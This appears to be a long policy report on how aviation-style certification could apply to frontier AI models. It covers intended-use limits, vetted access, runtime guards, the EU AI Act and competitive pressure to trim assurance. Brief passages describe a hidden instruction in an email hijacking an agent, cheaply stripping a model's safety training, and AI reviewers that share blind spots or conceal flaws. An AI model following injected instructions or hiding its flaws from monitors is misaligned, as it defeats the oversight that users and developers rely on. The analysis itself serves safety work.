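The industry standard is running late too. ED-324, which the American body SAE International calls ARP6983, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the drafters were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026. By late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave the end of the year as the target. The first issue excludes models that keep learning in service, and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is not due until June 2027. Most frontier models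 would fall outside the first issue, even for minor functions on the aircraft, because their makers train them partly by reinforcement learning.

Collins Aerospace has made progress with one small example, a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes and replaces a slower algorithm. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that Collins deliberately chose a Level D function, in which the pilot always decides. Collins gave the FAA the network's design, operational design domain (ODD), training data and test results, and Collins and the FAA agreed on how that evidence could satisfy existing rules. The network did not face lighter requirements for being a small part of a larger system.

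Defining the domain is difficult even in aviation, where the inputs to neural networks are usually measurements or images, which are much easier to delimit than conversation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls it a key remaining challenge to define the conditions for the whole system, derive those for the learned component, and trace both through to the network.

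### The argument for frontier models

The case for making frontier AI affordable to assure by restricting its use needs four premises.

1. A company can define a use precisely enough for others to tell what falls outside it.
2. It can hold the model to that use.
3. Evidence about that use is enough to justify confidence in the product.
4. The narrowed product is still worth selling after the company has paid for assurance.

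If all four hold, a company can reach a high level of confidence without examining everything its model can do.

Defining intended use by topic tends to fail. For example, a question about how much paracetamol would harm a dog could be pet care, medical advice or preparation for a poisoning. Defining it by setting works better, because a company can specify which employees may use the model, which documents it reads, which tools it has and what form its answers take. According to the blogger's guide, EASA's draft treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. Assurers can tell whether the model was working within the conditions they had examined, even though they can't tell which rule produced an output.

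People also use products outside their approved purpose for good reasons. American doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions its regulator never considered, which is called off-label use. In a 2006 study, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford found that 21 per cent of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that most of those had little or no scientific support. Those doctors were trained professionals in a heavily regulated field, whereas a chatbot's users are mostly untrained and can easily try new uses.

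### Written limits and built-in limits

A company can write a limit on use into its terms or build it into the product. A written limit affects only people who comply with it. Suppose a recipe assistant has 10 million users, its terms rule out medical questions, and 2 per cent of users ask one each month anyway. The product then handles 2.4 million medical questions a year, though nobody has assured it for that use.

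A built-in limit makes the other uses impossible, or at least harder. Suppose an insurer uses a frontier model to sort claims into 12 categories, and ordinary software discards any output that isn't a category number. No prompt can make this product print instructions for a bomb, even if the model could write them. The product can still mistake each category for any of the other 11, but an analyst can list those 132 errors and estimate what each would cost. The software that enforces the limit is a few lines long, and engineers can verify it by existing methods.

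Most products need freer output than that, so companies rely on training the model to refuse, filtering text at run time, or controlling access. Users can sometimes bypass all of these.

If a company publishes a model's weights, it can't rely on users to follow the licence or keep the built-in limits. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on one of them. In 2023 Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to remove its safety training. A developer can therefore base a safety case for a published model on what the model is unable to do, but not on licence restrictions.

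### Whether evidence about one use is enough

The claims sorter comes close to satisfying the premise about evidence, because the model can only output a category. The maintenance scheduler is a harder case because, if it reads emails from contractors, one of them could contain a hidden instruction. Assurers would then have to examine everything the model could do with its tools, which may be far more than scheduling.

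Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA counts a model's output as intended behaviour when the input lies within the ODD and unintended when it lies outside. For an altitude adviser, simple software can check whether a temperature or weight is within range. No such check exists for whether an email is ordinary, so assurers must either limit who can write to the scheduler or assume that some of its inputs are hostile.

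A restriction on customers also doesn't limit the developer's own use of the model, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began. Evidence about the scheduler can justify selling it, but the general model behind it still needs assurance wherever the developer runs that model.

### What narrowing costs

Much of a frontier model's value comes from its generality. Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year from 1,000 uses, of which the ten most valuable bring in $4 billion, and that assuring one use to a high standard costs $20 million a year. If the company sells only those ten, it pays $200 million for assurance and loses $6 billion in sales. The lost sales are 30 times the assurance bill, but they don't appear in the accounts as a cost of safety. Assuring the other 990 uses to the same standard would cost $19.8 billion, more than three times what they earn, so the company would do better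 to drop them.

Grading avoids most of that loss because the company can hold harmless uses to a low standard and restrict only the dangerous ones. This works only if something stops customers of the general product from reaching the dangerous uses.

Another inexpensive option is to confine the model to work that people already check. In a paper for aviation directors, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If an engineer takes two hours to write a test and half an hour to check one, having a model write it saves up to three-quarters of the time without relying on the model's judgment. This approach fails if checking takes as long as writing, or if engineers start approving tests without reading them.

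Restrictions can also drive customers away. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products. A car maker that declined to certify its system for snow would be unlikely to face that reaction, because its customers don't expect one product to do everything.

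### Vetted access

Since 2025, AI companies have increasingly limited who can use their models' dangerous abilities. When Anthropic strengthened its filters against help with biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, it let vetted customers with legitimate scientific work apply for exemptions. OpenAI announced a similar programme for life-science researchers with GPT-5 that August. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people who verify their identity fuller use of its models for security work. Anthropic went further in April, offering Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

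Such programmes greatly reduce exposure, but by less than the number of users suggests. Suppose 50 organisations each give 200 employees access, and each employee has ten conversations a week. That makes 5.2 million conversations a year, compared with OpenAI's 624 billion, a 120,000-fold reduction. But security specialists use the model almost entirely for security, whereas only one ordinary conversation in a thousand was assumed to be risky. The number of risky conversations therefore falls only about 120-fold. The specialists may also be using a version with fewer safeguards.

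Vetted access has had clear benefits. Mozilla, for example, reported that a single release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. The effect on misuse is harder to measure, since an attacker who never gets access leaves no record of what he would have done. In the known failure, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the programme. The access list was a built-in limit, but it depended on the security of every organisation on it, so an assurer would have to examine the partners' security as well as the model.

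These programmes also tend to expand. OpenAI's cyber programme was expanding to thousands of individuals within about two months. That may well be good for defenders, but evidence gathered for 50 known organisations does not automatically apply to thousands of individuals, so each expansion needs its own hazard analysis. Vetting also works only while nobody else offers the same capability without vetting.

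### A component for unknown settings

Bloomfield and Rushby regard a foundation model, a large model on which others build products, as a component that will be used in unknown settings, so they leave hazard analysis to whoever builds the application. That makes sense when the grid company or the insurer builds it. But a developer that also sells a chatbot or an agent directly to the public is an application builder too, and is still responsible for that analysis.

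In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) distinguish "upstream" safety work, which examines a model's dangerous capabilities apart from any particular deployment, from "downstream" work on systems with a defined purpose. They would combine the two in one safety case, making the argument about the general model part of the argument about the whole system. They argue that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own, and that even help with a known biological threat leads to harm only if a user has hostile intentions and the necessary resources. This is a good reason to study the context in which a model is used, but it is less reassuring when a model has a billion users, some of whom have hostile intentions.

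If application builders do all the assurance work, each will pay for much of the same work. Suppose 1,000 firms build critical applications on one model, and each needs $1 million for a hazard analysis of its own setting and $5 million for evidence about the model's general behaviour. Together they spend $6 billion. If the developer gathers the general evidence once, even at ten times the cost to a single firm, the total falls to $1.05 billion, and the developer can recover its $50 million by charging each firm $50,000. The developer also has the training records, the weights and the earlier versions, which the firms usually can't examine.

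A developer may still refuse to make specific claims, because they invite lawsuits and reveal weaknesses to competitors. It would also have to renew the evidence for each new version, unless it kept the old version available for as long as its customers' safety cases depended on it.

The car industry already has a way to make such claims. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", such as a microcontroller, without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier states the conditions it assumed, and the car maker checks that they hold in its vehicle. Applied to AI, this suggests that the insurer could use a measured error rate on documents of a stated kind, if its own documents are similar. It could also use the share of hidden instructions the model followed when skilled attackers had a week to write them. "The model is safe" would not help the insurer, because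 it isn't about sorting insurance claims.

Two other kinds of claim carry over to almost any setting. One is a claim of inability, such as that the model cannot design a working pathogen. The other is a claim of basic quality, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to the quality of the metal in an aircraft part. For example, the developer might promise not to change a named version without notice. Basic quality costs little to provide, and without it an application builder can't be sure that earlier evidence still applies to the current model.

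### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act gives this division legal force. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes high-risk systems by their use, with examples such as software that sorts job applications or controls part of a surgical robot. The provider of such a system must manage the risks of its intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the Act, the intended purpose depends partly on the provider's instructions and advertising, so a company can't rule out medical use in its terms while advertising it.

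Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties that apply however the model is used. They must give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits, and developers of the largest models also have duties on systemic risk.

The Act's duties for models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses were also due to start in August 2026, but *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU approved changes to the Act in June that postponed them. Listed uses such as recruitment now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. A developer that releases a model every six weeks will release eight or nine more before the first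 of those dates. Until then, the Act requires developers to supply information about the component but does not require application builders to use it in a risk assessment.

The Act also covers off-label use. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties that follow. The original provider must normally give that company information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. Developers of general-purpose models must still provide their basic documentation. A written restriction does little to stop high-risk use, but it can leave the downstream company to gather most of the remaining evidence at its own expense.

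## Which other cost-saving methods carry over

Grading rigour by risk and narrowing the intended use both save money by leaving assurers less to examine. Engineers of certified systems save money in four other ways. They put a simple, thoroughly checked guard around a complicated component, reuse evidence from earlier versions, argue directly for a system's safety instead of working through a fixed checklist, and automate some of the checking. Each method depends on properties that frontier models often lack.

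### A simple guard around a complex component

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio without effect. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce a general method, in which a simpler system monitors one that can't be verified, such as a pilot, and intervenes when a failure is imminent. Auto GCAS is easier to verify because it only has to predict a collision and perform one manoeuvre.

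Engineers call one version of this the Simplex architecture. A complex main controller normally runs the system. A monitor watches it, and a simple backup controller takes over when continuing would be unsafe. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, verifying the monitor and backup gets no harder as the main controller grows, and engineers need not repeat that work when the main controller changes. Suppose the main controller has 500,000 lines of code, and the monitor and backup have 5,000 between them. If Level A work costs $1,000 a line and ordinary work costs an assumed $100, the whole system costs $55 million with only the monitor and backup assured to Level A, compared with $505 million if everything is.

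Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, then check that the result is in order. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, while the fast program needs some 20 million and the slow one up to 500 billion. The fast program must also be unable to add, delete or alter items, or it could pass the check by returning an empty list. With that restriction, the system always sorts correctly, even if a person does the rearranging instead of the fast program.

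Engineers can calculate whether a steering command would leave the aircraft in a state from which the backup could recover, even though nobody can usually tell in flight whether the command is the best one. The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup controller uses control laws from the older 747. The newer, more complex controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within limits that the old laws can handle.

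A guard also offers a way around Butler and Finelli's objection that two safeguards may fail on the same inputs. Rushby explains that if a monitor is simple enough to be possibly perfect, the chance of its being perfect does not depend on how reliable the main system is. Engineers can therefore multiply:

P(unsafe failure) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

If the main system fails once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of containing a flaw, the rate of unsafe failures is at most one in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate would take 30 million hours of testing.

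All this works only if checking a result is easier than producing it and the system has a safe state to fall back on. Frontier models that operate equipment often meet both conditions. For instance, before a power company carries out a model's switching order, ordinary software can calculate whether the order would overload a line. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose building cars and drones this way. The model would propose actions, but it would control the machine only while a monitor found the conditions safe.

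A weakness of their approach is that the monitor can receive wrong information. If a drone and its monitor rely on the same vision model, and the model wrongly classifies the landing site as empty, both will fail. Zheng and colleagues warn that errors in turning images into symbols can pass every format check and still invalidate the reasoning that follows. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because it compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, regardless of what the pilot believes.

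Conversation is much harder to guard. Judging whether a chemistry answer brings someone closer to a weapon can require as much knowledge of chemistry as writing the answer, and may depend on what the same person asked last week. AI companies therefore often use another trained model as the filter. This may prevent a lot of harm, but nobody can verify such a filter or seriously claim it might be perfect, so Rushby's multiplication does not apply. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that engineers must design the switching rule for each use case, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to design one for each.

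Unlike an aircraft, a chatbot can safely stop, but a filter that stops it may also block harmless conversations. If the filter wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would block about 12 million of the 12 billion conversations a week assumed for OpenAI by mistake. If one conversation in a million is dangerous and the filter catches all of those, about 999 of every 1,000 blocked conversations would still be harmless. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may itself be dangerous.

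### Reusing evidence after a change

Engineers who modify a certified program use delta assessment to avoid starting again. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004) covers the simplest case, a component that has not changed. The FAA accepts the component, such as an operating system, as part of a particular project and writes an acceptance letter. Later projects can use the component without a new review of its data, provided they keep to the letter's limits and raise no new safety concerns. Aviation Week reported that LynuxWorks received such a letter for its operating system LynxOS-178.

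The first project pays extra to prepare the component for reuse, and every later project must still test it with its own hardware and software. Suppose certifying the component costs $10 million, preparing it for reuse adds $2 million, and each later project spends $1 million on integration. Five projects then pay $16 million in total, instead of the $50 million they would pay if each certified the component separately. *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (Wildes and Gilliland, 2026) describes the aim as "certify once, deploy anywhere". That is a little optimistic, since the FAA stresses that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

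Any change to the component voids the letter. The companies involved must then trace the change through requirements, design, code and tests, and check its effects on memory, timing and data flow. Even a small change that engineers can trace can require a lot of work. In 2009 Klein and colleagues reported that they had proved the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all the others can do). One change they made during the project affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but redoing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort, because the change broke assumptions that much of the proof relied on.

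Delta assessment can also fail when nobody updates the analysis. In 2019 the Seattle Times reported that Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the 737 MAX's tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but the safety analysis Boeing had submitted to the FAA still gave the lower figure.

Retraining a frontier model can alter nearly all of its parameters, and no document traces any behaviour to particular parameters. Engineers would therefore have to treat all of the model's behaviour as possibly affected. Evidence about things that retraining doesn't change would remain valid, including evidence about the code that runs the model, the access controls and the security of the data centre. Evidence about a Simplex-style guard would also remain valid, because it never depended on the model.

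Developers can also reuse tests from one release to the next, but not the results. If a set of tests costs $700,000 to design and $300,000 to run and interpret, a developer that uses it for four releases pays $1.9 million instead of $4 million. The saving shrinks if the tests leak into the training data or later models learn to recognise them. A sensible delta assessment for frontier models would therefore rerun every automated test and have people study whatever had changed.

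Medical regulators allow something closer to delta assessment for retrained networks. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device have future changes authorised together with the device. The maker must submit a plan that describes the specific changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that assesses skin lesions might plan to retrain it on pictures from new cameras, and commit to releasing a new version only if it detects at least 90 per cent of cancers in a set of test images that were not used to develop it.

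The maker can then release every version that passes, without submitting a new application. The FDA aims to decide on the most common kind of application within 90 days of review, so without a plan, a maker with four updates a year would have an application under review almost constantly. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can seize devices whose makers depart from their plans.

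These plans work because each device has a defined job and its maker can say in advance what will change. A frontier developer usually knows only that its next model will be better at most things, and discovers many of the details afterwards. It could still write a plan for a small update, such as training a model to refuse fewer harmless medical questions, with pass marks on a fixed set of misuse tests. Such a plan would have caught the weakened refusals that SecureBio found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, only if its tests covered the subjects where refusals had weakened.

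The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a more general rule that allows lighter treatment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code need outside evaluators unless a model has already been proven comparably safe or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies also do not have to publish summaries for similarly safe models.

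*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can demonstrate that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, those two will need little further work. If a full assessment cost $1 million and a light one $100,000, assessing all three would cost $1.2 million instead of $3 million.

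The rule will help much less with the next flagship model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, and a new flagship is meant to score higher than its predecessor. Similar scores are also weak evidence of similar safety, because a model can become easier to jailbreak without getting better or worse at mathematics.

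### A safety case instead of a checklist

A standard such as DO-178C sets the same objectives for every program at a given level. Rushby notes that these objectives may require too much work in some areas of a particular system and too little in others. A safety case starts from the claim that this system is safe and includes only the evidence needed to support it, so he thinks safety cases could give stronger assurance at lower cost. For example, the finished program needs extensive testing partly because the compiler that produces it from source code might introduce errors. If engineers have strong evidence that the compiler is correct, they may be able to replace some of the tests with cheaper analysis of the source code.

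Dropping an item is risky if nobody knows why it was on the list. For instance, a developer that replaced MC/DC with another thorough test could unknowingly lose MC/DC's side benefits, such as more detailed requirements.

Safety cases can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Rushby says an independent review found its safety case worthless. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

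*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) accepts that traditional assurance is often slow and expensive, but proposes more rigour as the remedy. Each step of the argument should follow deductively from the ones below it, which can require additional evidence. In their later work on AI, Bloomfield and Rushby describe how reviewers attach specific doubts, called "defeaters", to any part of the argument. Developers must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Some of the saving comes from standard sub-arguments that an authority has approved in advance, so developers don't have to justify a familiar technique every time they use it.

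Frontier developers have no checklist as long as DO-178C's, so for now a safety case would add to their costs. It could save money later if lawmakers would otherwise copy aviation's objectives. A developer required to measure neuron coverage, for instance, would spend a lot on evidence that shows very little, and a safety-case regime could let it skip that work. But few approved sub-arguments exist yet for trained models, and developers often can't tell which work is needless because they don't know why a model behaves as it does.

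Safety engineers have criticized the safety cases that researchers have sketched for frontier AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most of these sketches concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. In other industries, the argument begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe, for example, rests on decisions engineers made throughout its development as well as on the tests it passed. Feakins and colleagues also found a sketch that gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what its writers already believed.

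Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case includes collecting evidence throughout development. Their version would cost more than a report written shortly before release because the work would begin before training. But a record of why a company removed certain biology papers from its training data could support the safety cases for several generations of models.

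The comparison with engines is limited because engineers can calculate how a thicker turbine blade will behave, whereas an AI developer has to train the model to find out. Good decisions during development are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine, and the safety case would have to rely more on tests.

### Automating the checking

Before AI could help, a complete proof of a program's correctness took a great deal of work. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. Klein and colleagues spent another 20 person-years on the proof, including 9 on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The remaining 11 are five times the effort of writing the kernel, a ratio slightly below Aviation Week's range for Level A. They expected the proof of a similar kernel to take only 6. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, however,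 a program of a million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years to prove.

Certifiers usually also have to read large amounts of evidence and judge whether it is sufficient. In 2019 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a programme to automate this work, called ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification of Software). It funded tools to generate evidence, organise it and assemble it into arguments. One of these tools, Clarissa, supports Assurance 2.0 and can partly automate the choice of standard sub-arguments. The programme dealt with conventional software, which has requirements and readable code for the tools to work on.

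AI has since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood for more than two decades, came with such a proof. A kernel needs a proof that is long rather than deep (seL4's ran to about 200,000 lines), but it is reasonable to expect the cost of that kind to fall a great deal too.

Zheng and colleagues recommend a cycle in which a model proposes a program or proof, an independent tool checks it, and the model uses any errors to try again. Nobody has to trust the model, because a small, well-understood checker tests whether the proof is valid. The checker cannot establish whether the specification describes what people need, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a model may write a specification that is consistent but misses the intended requirement.

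The aircraft accidents on record came from bad requirements, which suggests that most of the danger lies there. The project described earlier took one person-year of coding, two of requirements and design, and five of verification. If AI cut the verification effort by 90 per cent, the total would fall from 8 person-years to 3.5, and the share spent on requirements and design would rise from 25 to 57 per cent. The saving is large, but the work most likely to prevent an accident would take as much effort as before. The specification for seL4 was about 4,900 lines long, and somebody had to judge whether it was the right one.

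Cheap proofs will help frontier developers mainly with the software around a model. For example, a developer could prove that a test environment gives a model no access to the internet except through one monitored channel. Such a proof would be valuable after the Hugging Face break-in, but it would cover only the routes the developer had thought to include. Proofs about the model itself still require a formal rule for behaviour such as not helping anyone build a bomb, which a faster prover does not provide.

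Much of the remaining work, such as grading conversations or reviewing a hazard analysis, has no small checker, so developers increasingly use AI to check AI. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 per cent of flaws. If their errors were independent, together they would miss 1 per cent. If similar training made the second miss 80 per cent of the flaws the first missed, together they would miss 8 per cent. A model that had learned to conceal its flaws might also be poor at reviewing a closely related model.

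People can measure such errors by checking samples. If reviewers are tested on 300 known flaws and miss none, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that they miss less than 1 per cent. But somebody has to find or plant those flaws first, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than the ones a capable model would hide.

| Method | Condition | Verdict for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple guard | Checking is easier than producing, and a safe fallback exists | Works for equipment and tightly limited outputs, but not for open conversation |
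| Reuse of an unchanged component | The version and its conditions of use stay the same | Works while the developer keeps that version available |
| Delta assessment | Engineers can trace what a change affects | Fails for retrained models, though tests and evidence about surrounding software remain useful |
| Change control plan | The maker can specify changes and pass marks in advance | Works for small planned updates, but not for new generations |
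| Similar-model rule | A comparable model has already passed a full assessment | Works for smaller models in a family, but rarely for a new flagship |
| Safety case instead of a checklist | Developers know which work is needless, and reviewers are sceptical | Worth adopting, but saves little today |
| Automated proof | Someone can write the right formal specification | Works for surrounding software, but not for a model's general behaviour |
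| AI review of AI | The reviewer does not share the system's blind spots | Saves labour on common flaws, but gives weak evidence about rare or hidden ones |

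## Competitive pressure and the case for uniform requirements

A developer can also save money by doing less assurance, and competition gives it a reason to. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, argues that competing AI companies may spend less on safety than they would like. Applying this argument to assurance requires four premises.

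1. Assurance takes time and money, so a developer that does less of it can release sooner.
2. Releasing before rivals is worth more than releasing after them.
3. Buyers cannot tell thorough assurance from superficial assurance, so they will not pay extra for it.
4. Some of the harm from a failure falls on people other than the developer and its customers.

If these hold, each developer gains by trimming its assurance, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

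The premise that buyers cannot judge a model's safety is probably true. Askell and colleagues point out that airline passengers cannot judge the software that flies their plane, and buyers of a neural network are in no better position. Buyers could wait to see which models fail, but waiting would not protect them if the first failure were catastrophic.

The premise about being first is weaker. Askell and colleagues accept that latecomers often do better because they learn from the leader's mistakes and research. Anthropic opened Claude to the public months after ChatGPT appeared and still became a leading developer. But many customers switch to whichever model is best that month, so a lead of a few weeks may be worth a good deal even if it does not last.

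### A payoff table for two companies

Suppose two companies are about to release models into a market that will earn them a combined $10 billion before the next generation arrives. Each can choose full or trimmed assurance, and full assurance costs $1 billion more. If both make the same choice, they release together and split the market. If only one trims, it releases first and takes $7 billion, leaving $3 billion for its rival. Each model released with trimmed assurance adds $1.5 billion to the expected losses of both companies, because a serious incident would drive customers away from AI in general.

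| Profit in billions | B does full assurance | B trims |
|---|---|---|
| A does full assurance | A $4, B $4 | A $0.5, B $5.5 |
| A trims | A $5.5, B $0.5 | A $2, B $2 |

A earns $1.5 billion more by trimming assurance, whatever B does. It gains $2 billion in sales and saves $1 billion on assurance, while the added risk from its own model raises its expected losses by $1.5 billion. B has the same incentive, so both trim and earn $2 billion each, half of what they would have earned if neither had trimmed. The table leaves out harm to outsiders, who would also be worse off.

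If an authority enforces a requirement equally on both companies, the top left cell is the only possible outcome. Each company earns $4 billion, and neither loses its place, because both wait equally long. A company may therefore sensibly support a rule it would not follow alone.

The authority could enforce the rule as aviation authorities do, by keeping a product off the market until the evidence is acceptable. If it relied on fines instead, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught would have to exceed $1.5 billion. With a 50% chance of being caught, that means a fine of more than $3 billion.

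If releasing first brought in less than $0.5 billion of extra sales instead of $2 billion, full assurance would pay even without a rule.

Trust between the companies makes no difference in this table, because trimming pays against a careful rival as well as a careless one. It can matter under other conditions. Suppose courts judge a company by what is customary in its industry, so that trimming costs an extra $2 billion in damages, but only if the rival did the full work. Trimming against a careful rival then earns $3.5 billion instead of $5.5 billion, which is less than the $4 billion for full assurance. If p is A's estimate of the chance that B will do the full work, full assurance is the better choice when

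4p + 0.5(1 − p) > 3.5p + 2(1 − p), so p > 0.75

A voluntary agreement could help here by making each company more than 75 per cent confident that the other will keep to it, but in the original table no amount of confidence is enough.

### More companies, more hostility

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme race, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins outright. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A large μ means capability matters more than reducing precaution. Teams have a level of enmity, e, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

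Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full precaution if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive a separate formula for teams that all know one another's capabilities. With μ set to 1, the two formulas give these chances of disaster:

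| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more information about each other's capabilities all raise the danger. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. AI developers provide such information when they publish benchmark scores with every release. This concern applies to information about capability and gives no reason to hide evidence about safety.

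An equal requirement works especially well in this model because subtracting the same amount of precaution from every team's capability does not change the order of the teams. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, each team's expected payoff in the unregulated race is 0.25 (a 50% chance of winning multiplied by a 50% chance that the win is not a disaster). If both must take full precautions, each still wins half the time and the expected payoff doubles to 0.5.

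Real competition is less stark because companies release new models every few weeks, and a company that catches a rival cheating can respond in the next round. Askell and colleagues note that repeated games usually make cooperation easier, so single-round examples tend to be too pessimistic.

### Scope, time and the bar

Trimming can take several forms, and a rule that prevents one may leave the others open. Suppose full assurance means testing a model for ten hazards, with 3,000 trials for each, and releasing it only if there are no failures. By the rule of three, this would show that each failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A company in a hurry could economise in any of these ways:

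- It could cut the scope by testing for only five of the hazards. It would learn as much as before about those five and nothing about the others.
- It could cut the time by running 300 trials for each hazard. A clean result would then show only that each rate is below 1 in 100.
- It could lower the bar by running every trial but accepting up to 20 failures for each hazard. With 20 failures in 3,000 trials, it could again claim only a rate below about 1 in 100.

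Outsiders are most likely to notice when a company lowers its bar, provided it published the old one. They can sometimes learn how much time testers had, as with the one-to-three-week windows listed earlier. Cuts in scope are the hardest to detect, because system cards list the tests a company ran but seldom those it dropped.

A requirement that testers have a model for 45 days limits only how much a company can shorten testing. The company could still comply by running shallow tests for 45 days, and under competitive pressure it would have a reason to.

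### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic wrote in its new policy that if careful developers paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

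Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation, though the policy emphasizes it heavily. Anthropic also said that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that some of the safeguards it had planned for future models were probably beyond any one company. Protecting a model's weights against the most capable states, for instance, might require help from national security agencies.

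Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It has also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

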